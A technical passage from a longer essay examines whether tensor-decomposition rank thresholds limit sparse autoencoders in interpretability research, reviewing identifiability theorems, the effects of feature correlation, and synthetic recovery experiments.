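Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, proved that such a tensor also can't be the limit of tensors with fewer components. Some other tensors can be, so an observer with only an estimate of one could fit it as closely as desired with too few components.

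Kruskal's proof gave no way to find the decomposition. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, May 2026) gave a constructive proof, which uses random projections to turn the problem into a search for low-rank matrices. For third-order tensors at the limit of the condition, the running time is d^{O(k)}, where k is the smallest of the Kruskal ranks of the three sets of vectors, so the algorithm is fast only when one of those ranks is small. In a moment tensor all three are equal, and k must be at least about 2m/3, so the algorithm takes exponential time. In the autumn, Sivan's polynomial-time algorithm removed this obstacle and settled a question that had carried a $100 prize.

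Kruskal's condition is very sensitive to clusters. Five features in a four-dimensional subspace reduce k to 4 or less for the entire dictionary, and the condition then allows at most five features in total. The more general test by Lovitz and Petrov, which Sivan's algorithm also covers, looks at each group separately. It requires every group S of two or more features to satisfy

3 × rank(S) ≥ 2|S| + 2,

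where |S| is the number of features in the group and rank(S) is the dimension of their span. Five features in four dimensions just pass, and the rest of the dictionary can still bring the total to about 1.5d. Three features in a plane fail, so an exactly flat ring of months breaks this condition too.

Real features would rarely lie exactly in a plane, but being off the plane by less than the sampling error doesn't help. A practical version of these conditions would have to require a minimum distance from linear dependence.

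Regular spacing can also replace randomness. Muller, Robeva and Usevich (2021), in *Robust Eigenvectors of Symmetric Tensors*, studied equiangular tight frames, sets of unit vectors in which every pair has the same absolute inner product and the sum Σ a_i a_iᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The three vectors at 120 degrees are an example. They analysed the tensor power method, the repeated multiplication by a current guess that implicit methods use. If the vectors have equal weights and sum to zero, a guess near a true direction moves towards it at order three whenever

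2(m/d)α / (1 − α²) < 1,

where α is the common inner product in absolute value.

For a large frame, α is about 1/√d, so the condition becomes m < d^{3/2}/2, or about 131,000 at a width of 4,096. The exponent is again 3/2, even though the directions are not random. But equiangular tight frames are rare, and one of the required size may not exist at a given width. The three directions at 120 degrees fail the third-order condition because each step doubles the error in the angle, but they meet the fifth-order version.

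Ma and colleagues have a theorem that covers any unit vectors a_i whose similarities stay below a fixed limit ρ, but it needs high-order moments. The required order grows in proportion to (1 + log σ)/log(1/ρ), where σ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ a_i a_iᵀ. For the largest Sonnet dictionary, σ would be at least 4,096 if the model's width is 8,192. With ρ = 0.9, the ratio is about 88, and the theorem multiplies it by a constant and a factor that depends on the required accuracy. A tensor of order 88 is far too large to compute.

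### What correlation does to the components

The results so far all start from a tensor whose components are the features. For activations, this is true only if the features are independent. Suppose two features are each on with frequency p and off otherwise, and their correlation is r. Write w for p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), the third cumulant of one such feature. For a test direction u, let s = ⟨a_1, u⟩ and t = ⟨a_2, u⟩. The third cumulant of the activations along u is then

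w [s³ + t³ + 3r(s²t + st²)].

The last term comes from averages such as E[x_1² x_2], which are zero for independent features. At r = 1, the expression in square brackets is (s + t)³, so the tensor has a single component in the direction a_1 + a_2. No method could separate two features that always occur together, because the data contain only their sum.

For r between 0 and 1, the tensor still has exactly two components, but they are not the features. They point along a_1 + k a_2 and a_2 + k a_1, where

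k = [1 + r − √((1 − r)(1 + 3r))] / (2r).

At r = 0.5, k is 0.38. If the true directions are perpendicular, the recovered ones are only 48 degrees apart. Jennrich's algorithm would return them without any sign of failure, since they are the correct decomposition of the tensor. The covariance could reveal the problem, because two independent features along the recovered directions would give a ratio of cross terms to main terms of 0.67, but the actual ratio is 0.5.

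This happens with two features in a space of any width, so no rank threshold prevents it. Negative correlation is nearly harmless for rare features, because two features that never occur together have a correlation of about −p, which is close to zero.

Weak positive correlations can still add up to a large effect. A topic might cover one token in 10,000 and have 100 features, each active independently on a tenth of the topic's tokens and nowhere else. Any two of these features have a correlation of about 0.1. The component for each feature is then roughly its own direction plus 0.1 times each of the 99 others. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the sum of those 99 terms is about as long as the feature's own direction. This sum points towards the topic's average activation, so an observer who knew the topics could remove the problem by subtracting each topic's average.

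Hierarchies cause a more troubling error. Suppose a child feature, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, is active only when a parent feature for San Francisco is active. When both are rare, the third cumulant is close to

(p_parent − p_child) a_parent^{⊗3} + p_child (a_parent + a_child)^{⊗3}.

The decomposition finds the parent direction correctly but returns the sum of the parent and child directions instead of the child direction. A sparse autoencoder with feature absorption learns the same sum, so agreement between the two methods would be misleading. This weakens the case for using tensor decomposition as an independent check on a dictionary.

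With many features, co-occurrence can also change the number of components. Features that always occur together merge into one component, while partial co-occurrence adds cross terms that may require extra components. The tensor's rank can be anything up to the maximum for its size, so the dictionary size m may no longer be the right number to compare with a threshold.

### How much independence the theory needs

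*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) covers the case where there are as many features as dimensions. It proves that the cumulants still determine general directions when independence is weakened to pairwise mean independence, where knowing one feature's value doesn't change the expected value of another. If even one feature's expected value may depend on one other feature, a cumulant tensor of any single order no longer determines the directions in general.

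The weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, helps with signals that grow strong together but have unrelated signs. It helps little with on-off features. The expected value of an on-off feature fixes its whole distribution, so any two that meet the condition are fully independent. The condition then allows dependence only among three or more features, so a parent feature and its child violate it.

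Other work assumes some known pattern of dependence. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* studies what a tensor determines when some of the features' mixed cumulants are nonzero. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) assumes independence between groups of signals but not within them, which fits the topic example well. The cumulant is then a sum of one tensor per group, but separating the features within a group requires a further assumption.

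Correlations between features are also related to their directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. When compression was strong, words that occur together received similar directions and formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened as the compressed space grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, but returned with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The directions for the months formed a circle.

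Prieto and colleagues explain this by constructive interference. If "December" and "Christmas" usually appear together, overlap between their directions helps reconstruct both words. Training may favor similar overlap in a language model, although these autoencoders are much simpler than one. Features that violate independence would then also tend to have similar directions, which makes the error worse. For example, if two features have a similarity of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the recovered components have a similarity of 0.81.

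### Is the barrier a warning, irrelevant or optimistic?

The barrier is a useful warning for methods that assume no special structure in the features. Most pairs of learned directions look nearly random, and a noise-tolerant algorithm with a general guarantee should face the same barrier. In the block example, structure even lowers the threshold.

Wein's theorem doesn't apply to a language model. Known topics could raise the threshold by a large factor, and an observer can choose which texts to average over. These are reasons to look for structure that could make the barrier irrelevant, but nobody has shown that real features have enough of it.

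The case that the barrier is optimistic is stronger for third moments than for fourth moments. Without random directions, the general third-moment guarantees fall from d^{3/2} to between 1.5d and 2d, and even those assume exact tensors. For fourth moments, generic directions still allow about d² components. Correlation between features affects both orders and is probably a more serious problem than non-random directions, since it can give wrong directions even when there are few features and the moments are exact.

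### What a realistic theorem would assume

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is a good model for the assumptions. It requires every linear combination of up to 2K directions to be at least γ times as long as its coefficient vector, where K is the maximum number of active features, and it does not assume that the directions are random. For two directions with cosine similarity c, γ can be at most √(1 − c), which is about 0.32 when c is 0.9. A user could compute this bound for any pair in a dictionary, though not for every combination.

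The theory also allows features to co-occur. Its main recovery result requires that, in every pair, each feature is active without the other on some inputs. Another result covers hierarchies, in which a child feature never appears without its parent. In a test on two text-embedding models, autoencoders with 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered both broad and specific features best. The theorems describe dictionaries with nearly the lowest possible loss, but they do not give a fast algorithm for finding one.

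Ma and colleagues come closer to an algorithm in a theorem on dictionary learning that does not assume independence. For on-off features of equal frequency, their main condition requires that when one feature is active, any other given feature is very unlikely to be active. This excludes parent and child features. The theorem also requires mixed averages such as E[x_i³ x_j] to be zero, which is natural for values with random signs but not for on-off features. The dictionary can exceed the width only by a constant factor.

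A theorem for language models would need to allow close clusters of features, with a measurable minimum distance between them, and hierarchies in which each parent often appears without its child. It would also need to cover feature frequencies that differ by factors of thousands and state, with explicit constants, how much sampling error it tolerates. For features that form a ring in a plane, such as the months, it could reasonably guarantee recovery of only the plane, not of twelve separate directions.

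## Whether the thresholds limit sparse autoencoders at all

A sparse autoencoder trains on individual tokens, not on the averages that the thresholds apply to. Each token is a sum of only a few feature directions, and low-order averages lose much of that structure.

### What individual tokens reveal

Suppose a three-dimensional space has ten feature directions, and exactly two features are active on each token, with varying strengths. The mean, covariance and third moments contain 3 + 6 + 10 = 19 distinct numbers. The ten directions have 20 unknown angles, two each, so these moments can't determine the directions, however many tokens are used.

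The tokens are enough to identify the features. Every token on which features 1 and 2 are active lies in the plane through those two directions, so the data lie in 45 planes, one for each pair of features. Each plane can be found by choosing two tokens and checking whether others lie in the same plane through the origin. Each feature lies in nine of the planes, because it pairs with nine others. Barring coincidences, any other line lies in at most two, so the ten lines where nine planes meet are the features.

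This search becomes very slow when more features are active, because the planes become s-dimensional subspaces and the observer has to try groups of s tokens. The inner-product test that Arora and colleagues use is much faster. Suppose two tokens at a width of 4,096 are a_1 + a_2 + a_3 and a_1 + a_4 + a_5. The shared feature contributes 1 to their inner product. The other eight products are about 1/64 each with random signs, so they add only about 0.04 in total. An inner product near 1 therefore means that the tokens share a feature.

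The noise in this test is about s/√d, where s is the number of active features and d is the width. With 100 active features and a width of 8,192, the noise is about 1.1, which hides the shared feature. The test is therefore limited by the number of active features rather than by the dictionary size, m.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) picture the data as a graph that links any two tokens that share a feature. The tokens with a given feature then form a clique, meaning that each is linked to all the others. The cliques are easy to tell apart if different features rarely occur together.

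A sparse autoencoder's latents also pick out tokens that share a feature, though the autoencoder doesn't compare tokens in pairs. In the simplified training that Chen and colleagues analyse, the update to a latent's direction v is a weighted sum of tokens. The weight of a token y depends on ⟨y, v⟩ and is close to zero when ⟨y, v⟩ is below a threshold. The implicit fourth-moment method also uses a weighted sum of tokens, but the weight is ⟨y, v⟩³.

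These weights differ greatly. Suppose a model of width 128 has 4,096 equally common features, three of them active per token, and v already points along feature 1. Feature 1 is active on 0.07 percent of tokens, and those tokens have inner products with v close to 1. The other tokens' inner products with v are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15. With a threshold of 0.6, about 94 percent of the tokens that pass contain feature 1. With cubic weights, the tokens without feature 1 together contribute about twice as much along v as the tokens with it. The cumulant correction removes the average contribution of the tokens without feature 1, but not the sampling error in that contribution.

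Unlike a polynomial of degree three or four, a function with a threshold has averages that depend on moments of every order. A limit on third or fourth moments therefore doesn't apply to those averages.

### The reduction to tensor decomposition

Dictionary learning and tensor decomposition are still connected. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, turn the first problem into the second. They choose an even moment order k and compute, for any direction u,

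P(u) = average over tokens of ⟨y, u⟩^k.

P(u) is the moment tensor of order k, written as a polynomial. It is close to Σ ⟨a_i, u⟩^k if different features are rarely strong on the same token and mixed averages containing an odd power of any feature are zero. The two still differ because active features sometimes overlap, and averaging over more tokens doesn't remove the difference. Barak and colleagues therefore needed a decomposition algorithm that tolerates a fixed amount of error.

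As in Ma and colleagues' theorem for directions that need not be random, the order has to rise with σ, the largest eigenvalue of Σ a_i a_iᵀ. Since σ is at least m/d, it grows with the dictionary. If the squared similarity between u and every feature is at most 1 − ε, then

Σ ⟨a_i, u⟩^k ≤ σ (1 − ε)^{(k−2)/2}.

At a true feature, the sum is at least 1. Once k is large enough to bring the right-hand side below 1, high values occur only near features. For σ = 2 and ε = 0.1, this takes moments of order 16, and each doubling of σ adds about 13 to the order. For the largest Sonnet dictionary at a width of 8,192, the order is at least about 160. The number of samples in the theorem is d raised to a multiple of the order, so the reduction has no practical use at this size. Barak and colleagues were mostly interested in dictionaries only a constant factor larger than d.

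In return, the method of Barak and colleagues allows far more active features than the roughly √d of most earlier guarantees. It runs in time d^{O(log d)} when a small constant fraction of all m features is active, and in polynomial time if that fraction shrinks as a power of d.

The reduction turns dictionary learning into decomposition, so a better decomposition algorithm would give a better way to learn dictionaries. But a limit on decomposition doesn't carry over to dictionary learning. That would require a reduction in the opposite direction, which turns a low-order moment tensor into sparse tokens. In the example with ten directions, the third moments don't contain enough information to do this.

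Wein's theorem leaves open whether a fast algorithm could recover more than d^{3/2} features from tokens, so a sparse autoencoder that recovered 34 million true features wouldn't contradict it. Dictionary learning could have its own barriers, but proving them would require a separate argument about samples.

### What the recovery theorems require

Recent theory addresses sparse autoencoders directly. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified training method finds the features. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies which solutions have a low loss. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) examines when separately trained autoencoders must agree.

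| Theory | Dictionary size | Active features or latents | Directions | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | m up to any fixed power of d | A constant number | Independent Gaussian vectors | Exact sums of features; similar frequencies; little co-occurrence; many more latents than features |
| Tang and colleagues, a low-loss solution exists | No limit in terms of d; at least as many latents as features | A constant number on average | Every inner product at most a small ε | Non-negative feature values |
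| Tang and colleagues, exact condition for the lowest loss | No limit in terms of d | In effect, at most one | Every inner product at most ε | Each feature reconstructed perfectly when it is active alone |
| Nelson and colleagues | No stated limit | A fixed number k | Nearly perpendicular among the latents active on any two tokens | Low error on almost every token; varied combinations of latents |

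The theorem of Chen and colleagues comes closest to a guarantee for training. Under its conditions, training gives every feature a latent that points almost exactly along it, in a number of steps that doesn't grow with m. The number of features can exceed both d^{3/2} and d². The feature directions are random, as in the d^{3/2} result of Ma and colleagues, so the higher limit doesn't come from a more convenient arrangement of features.

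The largest Sonnet dictionary would not meet the theorem's other conditions. When one feature is active, any other given feature must be active much less than 1/√m of the time, where m is the number of features. For 33.6 million features, 1/√m is about once in 5,800 tokens. A feature that is active more often than that across all tokens breaks the condition even if it is independent of the rest. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law and 100 features are active per token, about 32,000 features are that common. Frequencies across the whole dictionary would also differ by factors of millions, whereas the theorem allows them to differ only by a power of log m.

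The number of latents the theorem requires is a bigger problem. If the s active features on each token are equally strong, it requires about m^{(s+3)/2} latents. That is m³ for three active features. For 100 active features and m = 33.6 million, the number has nearly 400 digits.

The reason lies in where training starts. Among M latents with random directions, the closest one to a given feature has a similarity of about √(2 ln M / d). The other active features add noise of about √(s/d) to that latent's inner product with a token. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

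√(2 ln M / s),

which doesn't depend on the width at all. With three active features and 16,384 latents, the ratio is 2.5, so the latent responds to its feature from the start. With 100 active features and 33.6 million latents, it is 0.6, and raising it to 2.5 would take a number of latents that grows exponentially with s. A latent that already pointed along its feature would have no such difficulty, since the noise at a width of 8,192 is only about 0.11 against a signal of 1. The hard part is finding the direction.

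Real training needs fewer latents than the theorem implies. Chen and colleagues prove the theorem for latents that learn independently of one another. In an ordinary autoencoder, once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so the other latents learn something else. When Chen and colleagues included this interaction in their experiments, a few latents per feature were enough. They also show that a feature needs far fewer latents if it is sometimes much stronger than other features on the same token.

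Tang and colleagues prove that a low-loss solution exists by setting both the encoder and the decoder to the true directions. They state the loss as proportional to ε², but the bound in their proof also contains a factor of m, which matters for a large dictionary. Their encoder has no offsets, so about half of all latents respond weakly to every token. With random directions, these weak responses add up to about m/(2d) times the original activation. For the largest Sonnet dictionary at a width of 8,192, the reconstruction would be about 2,000 times too long. Real autoencoders can learn negative offsets, which would suppress most of these responses.

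Their exact condition for the lowest loss assumes that almost every token has at most one active feature, but many real dictionaries have 50 or more active latents per token. In the same setting, they prove that gradient descent can get stuck with one latent covering two features while another latent stays dead, even when there are enough latents for every feature. They call this feature absorption, using the term more broadly than usual. They give no guarantee that training converges and no bound on the number of samples.

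Nelson and colleagues prove that autoencoders agree with each other, not that they recover the true features. One of their conditions is that, for every latent, some pairs of tokens share that latent and no other. Pairs of this kind also reveal a feature in the inner-product test. Another condition is that any combination of the latents active on two tokens has nearly the length it would have if those latents were perpendicular. While formalising their proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that an assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and strengthened it.

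Dictionary size alone would not break the length condition. If two tokens have 200 active latents between them and the directions are random, squared lengths at a width of 8,192 typically vary by at most about a third, however large m is. Nearly opposite latents would break the condition, because the sum of two latents with a similarity of −0.9 has only a tenth of the squared length of the sum of two perpendicular ones. Dense latents often come in such pairs, at least in Gemma 2 2B, and they are active so often that many pairs of tokens would include both.

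The largest Sonnet dictionary also falls short on reconstruction. The theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero, but the dictionary is known only to explain at least 65 percent of the variance, so up to 35 percent could be missing.

### Low error and agreement between runs

Sparse autoencoders with far more than d^{3/2} latents already train well, but this doesn't show that the barrier is irrelevant. Accurate reconstruction doesn't establish that the directions are right, or even which latents should be active.

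Suppose four latents in a plane point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Two different pairs of them describe the point (3, 3) exactly, since it equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) and (2, 1) + (1, 2). Nelson and colleagues use the same idea to prove that two autoencoders can have identical dictionaries and errors but activate different latents on the same tokens.

Their measurements show that error and agreement can move in opposite directions. They trained several versions of an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on activations of width 768 from Pythia-160M. They trained each version with several random seeds and matched the latents between each pair of runs. The table gives the average similarity of matched directions and the overlap between the sets of active latents, where 1 means identical sets.

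| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Allows negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also penalises overlapping latents | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also uses a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Runs of the version with the lowest error agreed least with each other. For the standard version, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents matched. Its average similarity of 0.813 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. If two latents at that angle are both estimates of one feature, at least one is 18 degrees or more from the feature's true direction. Some disagreement could be harmless, because two runs could learn different subsets of the model's features if it has more than 4,096.

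The number of latents in these autoencoders is only 19 percent of the d^{3/2} threshold, so runs can disagree well below it. Disagreement in larger dictionaries is therefore no evidence that the tensor barrier caused it.

Chen and colleagues compared runs close to the threshold, using autoencoders with about 66,000 latents, or about 1.1 times d^{3/2}, trained on feed-forward outputs of width d = 1,536 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They took groups of about 30 to 200 latents with the highest peak activations or the most selective responses and looked for close matches in two other runs. TopK autoencoders had the fewest matches. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had the most in three of the four comparisons, and the method that Chen and colleagues propose had the most in the other. At a fixed m and d, agreement between runs therefore depends considerably on the training method.

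*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists instability across seeds and identifiability among the challenges facing sparse autoencoders.

A participant in the 2024 forum discussion made an informal tally for Sonnet. They took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the one-million-latent dictionary and looked for related features among those listed for the 34-million-latent dictionary. Only seven reappeared, and the participant concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a consistent set of features.

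Another participant replied that the lists were never meant to be exhaustive, and was 80 percent confident of finding counterparts in the large dictionary for at least some of the missing features, given access to Anthropic's feature browser. This objection seems right, because a feature's absence from a short, hand-picked list is very weak evidence that it is absent from the 34 million latents. Feature splitting could also have replaced some of the original latents with narrower ones. The tally is therefore weak evidence about consistency, and it isn't evidence about the tensor barrier.

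### Tests with known features

Synthetic data avoid these problems because the researcher chooses the true directions and can check whether an autoencoder finds them. The table gives the sizes of four such tests.

| Test | Width d | Features m | Active features | m / d^{3/2} | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, co-occurrence | 48 | 256 | 3 | 0.77 | 1.43 |
| Chen and colleagues, uneven frequencies | 100 | 384 | 3 | 0.38 | 1.29 |
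| Chen and colleagues, comparison with TopK | 128 | 4,096 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.71 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.19 | 1.25 |

The comparison with TopK lies between d^{3/2} and d². Chen and colleagues generated 100,000 samples, each the sum of three random features, and trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent was much closer to it than to any other feature, which at this size requires a similarity of roughly 0.94. Both their method and TopK recovered nearly all the features, although each feature appeared in only about 73 samples.

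At a width of 128, third moments can determine at most 2,795 generic directions, even with unlimited data and computing. The autoencoders recovered about 4,000, which is good evidence that the third-moment limits don't apply to sparse autoencoders when very few features are active. This is also more than the proved limits for fourth-moment methods (1,638 with small errors and 2,709 with exact moments), but less than the conjectured limit of about 6,700.

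Chen and colleagues also ran a larger test with 65,536 features and 262,144 latents. They call it a case of high superposition, a label they apply roughly when m exceeds d². Recovery was again high when the latents' target firing frequency was in the range the theory predicts.

Recovery did fail in their other tests, when features co-occurred too often or when some were much rarer than others. With 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√m, or one in 16. With 384 features, they made half rarer than the rest. Training with a single target frequency for all latents began to miss many of the rare features once these were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. Giving groups of latents different targets recovered a good share of the rare features even when they were only 0.1 times as common. Real features differ in frequency far more than this.

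The test by Nelson and colleagues has a more realistic number of active features. Although m is well below d^{3/2}, the directions learned in different standard TopK runs had an average similarity of only 0.606, probably because half of the feature values were negative, which TopK handles badly. Allowing negative activations raised the similarity to 0.935, and the five-step encoder raised it to 0.999 with almost no reconstruction error. These figures measure agreement between runs, not agreement with the true directions. The data also can't be used to test third moments, because the feature values are symmetric around zero and so their third cumulants are all zero.

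None of these tests ran a moment method on the same data. At a width of 128, doing so would take little memory or compute. The fourth-moment matrix would occupy about 1 GB, and the algorithm of Ding and colleagues would need roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ operations for third moments, or a few seconds at the peak speed of a recent GPU. A researcher could also give each moment method the exact tensor, to separate failures caused by rank from those caused by sampling error.

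A more decisive test would need more active features. It could use a width of 1,024 and 131,072 features, with 50 active per token, all with positive values. That number of features is four times d^{3/2} and an eighth of d². By the earlier sampling rule, estimating the fourth moments would require at least 82 million tokens, and the spectral method of Hopkins and colleagues would take about five hours on one GPU, ignoring constants. An autoencoder could be trained on the same tokens. Repeating the test at several widths, with the number of features m growing as the same power of d, would show whether recovery depends on the exponent or only on a constant factor.

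If autoencoders kept recovering the features while the moment methods failed, the thresholds would not limit them in this more realistic setting. If the autoencoders failed too, the researcher could train a second set starting from the true directions. If training left those directions in place, the features would be a good solution that training from random directions can't find, so the autoencoder would have its own search barrier. If the directions drifted away, the loss would favour others, and a better search would not help.
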